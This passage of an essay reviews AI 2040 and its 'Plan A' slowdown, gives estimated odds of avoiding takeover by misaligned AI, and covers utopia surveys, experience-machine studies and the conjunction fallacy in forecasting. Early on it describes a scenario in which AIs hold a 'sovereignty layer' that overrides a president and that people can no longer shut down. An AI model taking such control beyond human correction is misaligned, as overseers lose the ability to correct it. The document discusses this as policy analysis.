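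Fees for using chips and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend". Every American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The writers call this gap "a concession to political reality" and don't consider it fair. Kokotajlo expects everyone to feel incredibly wealthy, with robots building new homes for whoever wants one, but he also expects old political factions and ideologies to break up. People still think at their usual speed, while their AI assistants think a hundred times faster.

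In Alexander's account, aligned AIs take over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government after 2040, and people keep the policy layer. A president still makes everyday decisions, but if somebody tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Hamamoto adds that people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut the AIs down. Human control over policy would then depend on the AIs continuing to respect it, as it does in Banks's Culture.

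Superintelligences next solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions and help governments plan the settlement of space, including auctions for galaxies. Alexander expects that people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that today's distribution of wealth would turn into permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people would buy up other people's galaxies, creating a permanent underclass, though one rich by present standards.

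### Scenario scrutiny

The group wrote a story because it thinks most AI policies stop looking workable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the procedure. The writer starts from a plausible situation, introduces the policy, and keeps asking what happens next. At each stage, the writer checks whether anyone is passing up an action that would serve their interests. If a country has an obvious reason to cheat, the story has to show it trying to cheat or explain why it doesn't.

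One of the group's examples is retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Written out as steps, the policy might work like this:

1. AI learns to do office work more cheaply than people.
2. The government pays redundant accountants to train as electricians.
3. There is enough electrical work for all of them at a decent wage.
4. The work lasts long enough to justify the training.

Step 3 is doubtful if millions of people retrain at once, and step 4 is even more doubtful, because the AI that replaced the accountants can also help design robots. In AI 2040, the share of all work done by machines, measured by value, rises from about 20 per cent in 2032 to 85 per cent in 2035. Someone who began a three-year apprenticeship in 2032 would qualify in 2035 and have to compete with those machines.

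These figures are the group's own. A reader who expects useful robots to take another thirty years could write a good step 4. The exercise is still worth doing because it shows that the case for retraining depends on how soon robots arrive.

The choice of story matters just as much when the group tests a law that would make AI companies liable for harm. The law makes no difference at the crucial moment of AI 2027, when OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to China, but the group concedes that liability might help in a story about criminals misusing AI.

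The group also found a gap in its own plan. It wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI could fully automate coding, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. In a policy paper, the phrase "subject to verification" could have hidden this problem.

### The other plans

The writers compare Plan A with several other ways America could respond in 2029. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates for most of them, along with the range of odds that five of the writers gave for each plan happening. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world.

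| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
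| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The story of Plan B shows one reason. The president merges the main American laboratories into a single project. Other countries ask how they can check what it is doing, but America won't let foreign inspectors in. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's main options are handing control to the AIs or escalating towards war.

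Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI, is not in the table. The writers consider it a serious competitor to Plan A, but they think an agreement to stop would eventually break down and the race would start again. Alexander notes that the New START arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

### Would the deal last?

The same objection applies to Plan A, which also needs an agreement to last for ten years. The agreement could fail if somebody trained a powerful AI in secret. Larsen (2026) estimates in *Plan A* that with a tenth of the computing power, the final climb to superintelligence would take six times as long. A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same relationship holds, the climb would take about 14 times as long, so one that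 would have taken a year from 2030 would last until 2044. But Larsen's estimate is uncertain, and the low end of the range would cut the time to little more than six years.

A member of the team defended the plan in a comment on a survey of reactions. They put the chance of a secret project reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously weakening by then at 50 per cent.

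That second figure is more worrying, because data centres keep growing during the deal. Kokotajlo says a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. If Larsen's estimate also works in reverse, ten times as much would shorten a one-year climb to two months. The critic Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder. AI 2040 relies on the data centres in Canada and Mongolia to address this problem, which assumes that a superpower can destroy very valuable equipment in another country during a crisis without starting a war.

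Lifland's 72 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a deal that has an even chance of failing. Even if people always avoided a takeover when the deal held, they would need to avoid one in 44 per cent of the cases where it failed, because 50 + 0.44 × 50 = 72. That is much higher than the 25 per cent Lifland gives for racing from the start. The 44 per cent could be right if the deal usually weakened late, after most of the alignment work was done, but an early collapse might leave the world worse off than if it had never tried a deal.

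### What readers objected to

Many people thought too much had to go right for the plan to work. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called it "a work of fantasy" because America makes only good decisions in it. The writers don't think it is likely either. Besides the odds in the table, Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20 per cent chance of Plan A or something like it, and say that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it is followed. Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard. If a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

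Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that any real future will include unlikely events. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected governments to shut most businesses and hand out trillions in cash. This is a fair point about politics, but governments did those things after people had started dying. Plan A requires them to act before the disaster, based on an argument that many experts reject.

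Mowshowitz also covers the objection that China would accept equality with America but not a treaty that preserved an American lead. If so, Mowshowitz thinks there may be no deal that both countries would sign, although other agreements have looked impossible until they were signed. A reader of the group's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably nationalise the AI companies, while one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal. Nationalisation wouldn't rule out a treaty, but it would make it much harder to spread AI among dozens of competing companies.

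Delay can also do harm. Another Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that if people had slowed AI ten years ago, there would be no AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Others answered that AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and that preventing superintelligence doesn't require restricting such tools. Alexander accepts that delay is risky, because wars and pandemics could happen in the meantime. He thinks that as people work on alignment, the risk from AI falls while the other risks add up, until waiting longer does more harm than good. But he expects Plan A to produce a cure for cancer by 2035, long before most people who oppose a slowdown expect one.

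That defence depends on the plan's enormous growth figures. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological argument. Mowshowitz also suspects the figures are optimistic, but thinks slower growth would hardly change the recommendation. Slower growth would still weaken Alexander's promise to impatient people, since they would give up more and get less in return.

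One sceptic offered to support an international agreement once AI pushed annual growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent. Waiting until then would avoid slowing down a technology that turned out to be ordinary. But Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, so someone would have to start building it before the sceptic was convinced.

Some readers find even success bleak. A commenter on *What's the Plan for Plan A Legislation?* calls a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and prefers Plan S. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped criticise drafts of the scenario, wants a much slower handover and complains that readers can't tell which parts the writers like and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz says the writers would also prefer a slower handover. Alexander says that if the AIs need until 2100 to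 be sure superintelligence is safe, people should give them that long. These answers are reasonable, but they don't fit well with a title that gives the date as 2040.

### Smarter people first

Some readers asked why the writers hadn't considered making people more intelligent before building superintelligent machines. Under this proposal, countries would stop AI development at its current level, use biology or brain implants to raise human intelligence, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Larsen does list intelligence enhancement and human uploads among the conditions that could end a Plan S halt, but the writers have not developed the idea into a scenario.

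This proposal would use enhancement to keep control of AI, which combines the two pictures that Havens contrasted. It also responds to a difficulty Kokotajlo admits. He thinks a decade would probably not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment. Plan A therefore relies on perhaps a billion human-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed, but people then have to trust AIs to help make AI trustworthy. Cleverer humans wouldn't necessarily be good, but people have long experience of dealing with other humans.

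The main drawback of enhancement is the time it takes. One of the writers doubted that brain implants would raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, and said a different view would probably have led to a different scenario. Supporters of enhancement mostly have more hope for choosing or altering embryos' genes. They think this could add at least two standard deviations, enough to raise an average person's IQ to 130, a level about one person in fifty reaches today. But a child conceived in 2030 would be only nine or ten in 2040. The method suits a halt of thirty or forty years, but the writers doubt any halt would last that long.

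### Who should write the story?

Under Alexander's rule, other countries must follow their own interests, so the writers can't make everybody cooperate. The rule exempts the American government, though, and persuading it to adopt the plan may be the hardest part. AI 2040 therefore tests whether the plan would work if America adopted it, but says much less about how likely America is to do so.

Some evidence suggests that the story was a real test of the plan. While writing it, the writers found that the verification technology was missing, and they changed the plan. They also included a branch in which China runs a secret project, published their low odds, and asked Ngo to post his remaining criticisms when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is close to what Ngo wanted.

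The British government avoids part of the problem by writing the futures before the policy. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures with no new British policy in them, so that officials can try the same policy in each. The writers can't rig those futures for a plan they haven't seen. But because the futures are already written, nobody in them can react to the policy, and AI Futures Project expects most plans to fail because of such reactions.

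Using several scenarios also makes it harder to become attached to one. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on an early estimate and never revise it. AI Futures Project considers this anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of its own method.

Lifland's table compares a plan the group developed for about a year with rivals it only sketched. Writing a rival plan out in full might expose more faults, but its supporters might also know how to fix faults that its opponents consider fatal. Larsen has asked for equally detailed scenarios of the strongest alternatives, including Plan S. It would be fairer if supporters of those plans wrote the scenarios and the AI Futures Project looked for the steps that fail.

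## Asking readers to rate utopias and simulated lives

Some readers of AI 2040 disliked the future it leads to even if everything goes to plan. Like the votes in Tegmark's poll, their comments came from volunteers and don't show how common this reaction is. A better way to find out is to describe a future to a few hundred people and ask whether they would want it, as Holden Karnofsky did with utopias. Philosophers have done something similar with the experience machine, a thought experiment about trading real life for a more pleasant simulation.

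### No utopia scored four out of five

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky recalls looking for serious work on what a much better world might be like, hoping for social science but finding literary criticism. The main anthology was nearly all fiction. When he asked people at a conference on utopias why they had come, they often said it was close by.

He therefore took the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some more himself, and had several hundred people rate them on a five-point scale through the online service Positly. Every utopia averaged below 4.

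Respondents rated a world built around freedom highest. People there can do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, including buying and selling whatever they like and choosing their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Karnofsky was surprised by the result, since his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he wrote that centered on government did very badly.

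The winning description also says that everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", so some people may have voted for happiness rather than freedom. But a version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom was popular in its own right. The failure of the government-centred world is harder to interpret because Karnofsky wrote the description himself, and someone who believed in such a world might have made it sound better.

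Single features did much better than whole worlds. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports average scores of 4.5 or more for "no one goes hungry", for a world without violent conflict, and for an end to discrimination by race or gender. People can like nearly every part of a utopia and still dislike the whole. Suppose a description has ten features, and nine people in ten like each one, for unrelated reasons. Only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, will like all ten, and one hated feature may be enough to put someone off living there. The three features above also do well because each removes something bad, and people agree much more about what they want to get rid of than about how they would then like to spend their time.

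### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias put readers off for three reasons. They sound dull because they have little conflict, and struggling with something gives people much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships and jokes. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and each appeals to a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

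His main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, choose their own jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky agrees that each sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement, yet he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. The details make this impression worse, since the community raises children together, disapproves of saying thank you, and has counsellors who help members follow its code.

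By this point it reminds Karnofsky of *Brave New World* (1932), which Aldous Huxley meant as a dystopia. Its world is rich and peaceful, the state engineers and raises all the children, and hardly anyone has to wait for anything they want. An outsider called the Savage demands poetry, danger and sin instead. One of the world's rulers answers that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, to have cancer and to catch typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all. Readers often admire how cleverly Huxley turns a utopia into a dystopia. Karnofsky suspects this is easy, because any future sounds worrying if someone describes it in enough detail.

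That is a little unfair to Huxley. In the novel, the state deliberately stunts some embryos so they grow up fit only for menial work, and a reader can object to this without being dull-minded or afraid of change. But Karnofsky's explanation fits *Walden Two*, where nobody does anything nearly so bad.

Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes a more cynical explanation from Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. On this view, people praise peace and fraternity because it makes them look good, but they really want to rise above others by winning fights, and a utopia has few fights to win. This might explain why readers find utopias dull, but not why they gave such high scores to a world without violent conflict, unless they were also trying to look good when they gave those scores.

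A low score may also reflect the reader more than the future. Karnofsky notes that most people from a thousand years ago would probably think our world a horrible dystopia, although it is better on the whole. The essay *Eutopia is Scary* goes further and argues that a better future would make us uncomfortable because it is better, and that writers fail when they try to make utopia comforting and safe. It quotes George Orwell, who found the noble horses in *Gulliver's Travels* "remarkably dreary". But anyone can use this argument to defend a bad utopia. The rulers in *Brave New World* also think that their ancestors were too short-sighted to accept a better life. Readers' discomfort is weak evidence, but a writer who dismisses it needs some other way to show that the future is good.

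### Four doors

Karnofsky concludes that when writers describe daily life in a utopia, it sounds dull, homogeneous and alien, but when they leave it out, readers have nothing to picture and don't much care.

One of his examples of a vague utopia is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2010), first published in 2008. In the letter, one of the reader's possible future selves describes how good life is, to persuade the reader to choose it. Bostrom asks readers to remember the best moments of their lives and imagine going much further in the same direction. He says so little about houses, jobs or governments that it is hard either to disagree with him or to know what one would be agreeing to.

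The other example is the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the philosopher Robert Nozick. *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Nozick's list of people who could hardly all want the same life, which includes Picasso, Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi and the reader's parents. Nozick therefore proposes a framework for many utopias, in which anyone can found, join or leave a community, and the state only protects rights and makes sure that agreements are voluntary. Karnofsky notes that the winner of his survey resembled this framework. The framework deals with homogeneity better than any single community could, but leaving is much easier for a rich adult than for a child who grew up in one community and knows nobody outside it.

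Some novelists avoid dullness in another way, by writing a "critical utopia". A review in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons describes this as a story about a society that is radically better than ours but still unfinished and changing, which leaves room for conflict.

Karnofsky's own answer is a range of utopias, from conservative to radical. The most conservative is today's world without cancer. Readers can then remove anything else they consider plainly bad, such as hunger or racism. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would call a dystopia.

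He puts two worlds in between. In the more conservative one, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people spend their time on art, games and science, or on supporting others who do. One work of art might put its audience through fifty years of a simulated life, including a marriage and a divorce, so that they can hear a certain song in a bar at the right moment. People call the whole experience a song. This world still has money, ambition, jealousy and failure. The more radical world is similar, but meditation and other practices have made almost everyone calmer and kinder. Karnofsky admits it already sounds a bit duller.

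Finally, he imagines a waiting room with four doors, one for each of these worlds. People choose a door and how they will be able to reconsider. They might keep a passcode that lets them leave at any time, or forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Anyone can design another world and add a door. People live long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, or 480 to 560 years in total, well beyond Elina Makropulos's 337.

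Karnofsky finds this combination somewhat satisfying, though he wouldn't say the same of any of the four worlds alone. One advantage is that nobody has to live in somebody else's utopia. But if a couple want different doors, at least one of them must give up either the world they prefer or the other person. The option to forget the waiting room is also troubling, because anyone who takes it lives for years with a false idea of where they are. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that matters.

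### Would you plug in?

In the same 1974 book, Nozick imagined a machine that can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. They float in a tank with electrodes attached, but they don't know this and think they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life, and told them to ignore practical matters such as who would look after the machines and whether other people needed their help.

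His target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how good a life is for the person living it. The argument has three steps:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant real life.
2. Most people would nevertheless refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters, such as contact with reality.

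Nozick thought people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person. As the New Statesman (2025) puts it, we value being kind, not only the experience of being kind.

Many philosophers treated this as a decisive refutation of hedonism. But the third step fails if something else explains the refusals better. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews research in which about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people avoid such mistakes much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

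The philosophers Felipe De Brigard, Dan Weijers and Richard Rowland tried to remove such distortions by changing the story.

| Version of the choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| You are already in the machine, and in reality you are in prison | 24 | 87% |
| You are already in the machine, and you know nothing about your real life | 24 | 46% |
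| You are already in the machine, and in reality you are a multimillionaire in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger has lived half in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable | 82 | 54.5% |
| A stranger has lived half in each, and both are equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |
| An updated version of Nozick's original | 140 | 42% |
| The same, but your family and friends have all plugged in | 101 | 68% |

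### Starting inside the machine

De Brigard asked about people who are already in the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man in sunglasses turns up one Saturday morning, apologises, and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged.

If people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should want to leave on learning they are already inside. Only about half did, even when told they would be rich and living in Monaco outside it. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real, which is status quo bias. Asking people whether they would leave the machine, instead of whether they would enter it, is a version of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test.

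Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between Monaco and an unknown reality was a single student, and the margin of error on either figure is about 20 percentage points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that 13 per cent chose reality, which is the result for the prison. That makes the reversal look stronger than it was, because someone could care a great deal about reality and still not want to spend life in a maximum-security prison.

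The other two results support Nozick more than they first appear to. About half of the students said they would give up everyone and everything they had ever known for a real life, even though in one of the two scenarios they had no idea what that life would be like. Some may just have been curious, but attachment to the familiar can't explain their choice.

The reversed story is also biased, since the familiar life is now the one in the machine. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) used a similar story to argue that status quo bias best explains most people's answers to Nozick. For a later paper, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers wrote a version in which neither life is more familiar. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly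 all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good and will forget choosing. A small majority of respondents thought the machine would be best for him.

That is nearly 40 points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 points of the increase to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives, so status quo bias could account for up to 24 points, a large effect that still leaves much of the increase to other causes.

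### When both lives are equally pleasant

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as reality. A person can value both and still think a vastly more enjoyable life is worth having even if it isn't real. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

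Rowland therefore told people that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist believes. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself.

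A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by living the real life. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should pick it, because there is a 1 per cent chance that it is better for him. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, which could be tiny. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that people may prefer the real life for moral reasons, because someone living in the real world can do some good there.

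Nozick's argument probably still works in a weaker form. Hedonism implies that reality has no value of its own, so it is a problem for hedonism if people give reality even a small weight, provided that their judgements are evidence of what is good for them. But Nozick's original example made that weight look much larger than it is. When the machine offered a far better time and neither life was the familiar one, about half of Weijers's respondents were willing to give up reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still uses the reversed case to argue that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the reluctance to plug in.

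Weijers's two newest versions suggest that many people who say they want reality mainly want to be with their friends. The machine in these versions serves one person at a time and includes improved copies of everyone that person knows. The share who thought they should accept rose from 42 to 68 per cent when their real family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Staying outside would not have brought those people back, and the copies were better than having no company. The couple in Karnofsky's waiting room are therefore a serious difficulty, because people may choose a door mainly by who else is going through it.

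In Weijers's earlier test, only 16 per cent accepted the machine, compared with 42 per cent in the later one. This doesn't show that the machine has become more popular, because the wording had changed and the earlier respondents were university students, while the later ones were Americans working online. People who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many traits at once and hadn't yet corrected for chance findings.

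### Why writers drift towards empire and catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll on Tegmark's outcomes, has also tried to get people to write about better futures. Entrants to its 2022 worldbuilding contest had to describe a world in 2045 where AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years. That world had to have avoided major war and other global catastrophes, and its future had to look bright. Each entry had to include a timeline of the years up to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions, and an original piece of art, video or other media.

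These rules address Karnofsky's dilemma by requiring detail. Entrants must describe an ordinary day in their stories and use the timeline to explain how the world got there. But detail may also be dangerous, because a vivid and attractive future could make readers willing to drop safeguards or sacrifice other things to reach it. *What if AI development goes well* considers this danger and responds that people can treat a utopia as a possible destination and change it when they think of something better. This is good advice, though people who are strongly attached to a particular future may not follow it.

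In Liu, Palmer and Erkers (2026), *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, two novelists discuss why writers so often imagine something worse. Ada Palmer, who is also a historian, says that empires are common in fiction because they are easy to write about. A few characters hold all the power, so what they do matters. A republic with 52 overlapping political offices is much harder, and Palmer invites anyone who doubts this to try writing a novel about the European Union. If that's right, the imagined futures available to readers are biased against the societies that spread power most widely, and so allow for the most kinds of life, because those societies are the hardest to write about.

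Palmer also thinks people misjudge which problems are hard. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch could imagine political change but not the end of disease, yet people have made more progress against plague than against war. Writers today might be making the opposite mistake when they imagine every disease cured by 2035 but politics much the same.

Ken Liu, the other novelist, is suspicious of grand historical comparisons because calling a change inevitable lets people avoid responsibility for it. He traces the fear of losing work to AI back a century or more. He says customer service was a respected profession until companies gave workers scripts to follow, which made the workers easy to replace with a language model. On this view, a future without jobs frightens people partly because their jobs have already lost much of their meaning, which a utopia offering only leisure wouldn't restore.

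### Endless youth without superintelligence

Recent polls have asked Americans about many of the separate elements of these futures. *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes a series that a user of the LessWrong forum paid for, starting in early 2025. Each poll surveyed a few hundred people who answer online polls for rewards, and the user weighted their answers to match the population.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed |
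|---|---|---|
| Living for ever in perfect health and youth, with the option to change your mind | 66% | 14% |
| Everyone works only on what they like, and robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| Cognitive enhancement for all | 42% | 19% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% |
| Everyone works only on what they like, and magic provides the rest | 38% | 34% |
| Safe, cheap and painless changes to anyone's appearance | 23% | 37% |
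| Building AI that improves itself | 12% | 69% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

The user had expected at least 80 per cent to support a world where nobody has to work, and tried the version with magic in case people disliked robots taking jobs, but support fell by 13 points. Other users suggested that people reject whatever sounds too good to be true, or can't answer a question about something they believe is impossible. That would be the same problem as when people refuse Nozick's machine because it might break down.

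Wording may also have raised support for living for ever. As one commenter noted, that question was about what respondents would choose for themselves, while others were about whether the world would be better. People might want endless youth but be unsure about a world in which everybody has it. Only 35 per cent thought that developing technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and the same share disagreed. However, telling people to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved hardly changed how many would choose to live for ever.

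Support for enhancement exceeds support for superintelligence by far more than question wording could explain. If the two samples are comparable, at least 41 per cent of Americans would accept endless youth and also call building superintelligent AI a bad idea (66 + 75 − 100 = 41). Those views are consistent, but few of the detailed scenarios offer endless youth without superintelligence. Even AI 2040 ends with superintelligence, though a cure for cancer comes years earlier.

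## Whether a story counts as evidence: experiments and track records

Polls can show which imagined futures people like, but not which of them could happen. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to use the stories themselves to judge what could happen, and called this generalizing from fictional evidence.

### Why a film is not an example

When Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought they were using the films as historical precedents, even though they didn't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, was due to start a nuclear war. But when they heard a proposal for a very clever AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in the film, much as they might bring up a war in a distant country.

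One problem with treating stories as evidence is that writers choose events for their drama. Nick Bostrom has pointed out that films almost never show humanity dying out suddenly with nothing to replace it. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Allowing for this bias doesn't solve the problem, because a novelist also has to choose a single course of events, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 60 per cent chance and another 40 per cent, or admit to having no idea.

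The story people start from also anchors the discussion. Someone who begins with *The Terminator* will ask who would win a war between people and machines, and may never ask why there would be a war. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the films *2001* or *A.I.*, as if those were the only possibilities.

Yudkowsky's last complaint is that a famous story makes people overlook the alternatives. Most of the work in answering a hard question is usually finding the right answer among the possible ones, and checking it is comparatively easy. A yes-or-no clue can at best halve the number of possibilities, so singling out one in a thousand takes about ten clues, and one in a million about twenty. Anybody who starts by asking whether machines will put us in capsules has picked out a very specific future without any of those clues.

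The same problem affects thinking about human enhancement. The Borg in *Star Trek* are people merged with machines, and they are pitiless. Viewers may later assume that connecting brains to computers would make people less kind, although the Borg are fictional and so aren't evidence for this. Yudkowsky once caught himself making a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain implants don't help much, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

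*The Stories We Govern By* takes the complaint about hidden alternatives into politics. Besides the people who fear extinction and those who want AI freed from restrictions, it considers critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It argues that all three groups tend to treat AI's course as settled, which leaves governments with fewer policies to consider. This is a reasonable reading of three manifestos, but nobody counted the policies that governments considered.

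### What a story can still show

Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, replies that the job of science fiction is to explore, not to predict. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he admits that there are "a zillion misses" for each success like Jules Verne's submarine. But a writer has to decide matters that an inventor can leave open, such as who will own the machine, pay for it and mend it. A good story is supposed to show the consequences of an invention, such as the traffic jams that come with cars. *Star Trek*, though, had something like the mobile phone but mostly missed spam and disinformation.

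Finn's best example is the legal scholar Ryan Calo's response to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi. Calo wrote that the story had revealed a connection in robotics law "that had never before occurred to me". The story didn't have to be true for this to be useful, because Calo could then check the connection against the law.

The right way to use fiction in an argument seems to be to test claims, expose assumptions and clarify values, none of which requires the story to be likely. If somebody claims that machines could take power only through a revolt, one coherent story in which they take it without a revolt refutes the claim. *R.U.R.* brings out a hidden assumption by making its audience ask who buys the robots, and *The Player of Games* helps readers find out whether they object to kind rulers who deceive them. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed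 59 papers and found that computer scientists mostly use scenarios in similar ways, for example to learn what people value or to prompt ethical reflection, though some also use them to anticipate risks.

Stories can suggest alternative futures as well as hide them. Finn once helped run a workshop for experts on nuclear weapons policy, who found it almost impossible to imagine a world without nuclear weapons. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people who have never read science fiction often picture the future as the present with jetpacks. Someone who knows many imagined futures is less likely to get stuck on one.

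### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely, even though the whole story will probably not come true. Even if every step were 95 per cent likely, the whole story would have only about a 60 per cent chance of coming true.

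This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that several events together can never be more probable than any one of them. Adding a detail to a story therefore can't make it more probable. But people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1982. They asked some people for the probability of an event in the following year, and others for the probability of the same event together with a possible cause.

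| Who judged | The event alone | The event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same congress | American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.36% |

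The figures are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating the average. Most people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still thought the invasion and the suspension together were more than three times as likely as the suspension, which could also have happened for other reasons.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a danger that the other group had overlooked. That would make the error a failure of imagination, but the detailed story would still have seemed likelier than the plain event. In other experiments, people could compare the detailed and plain statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent said he was more likely to have had a heart attack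 and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age referred to different men, the share fell to 29 per cent. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks, and stories consist largely of such links.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises forecasters to be alarmed by the word "and", and to lower the probability sharply each time they see it. Listing other reasons why two governments might break off relations would also have helped the forecasters in Istanbul.

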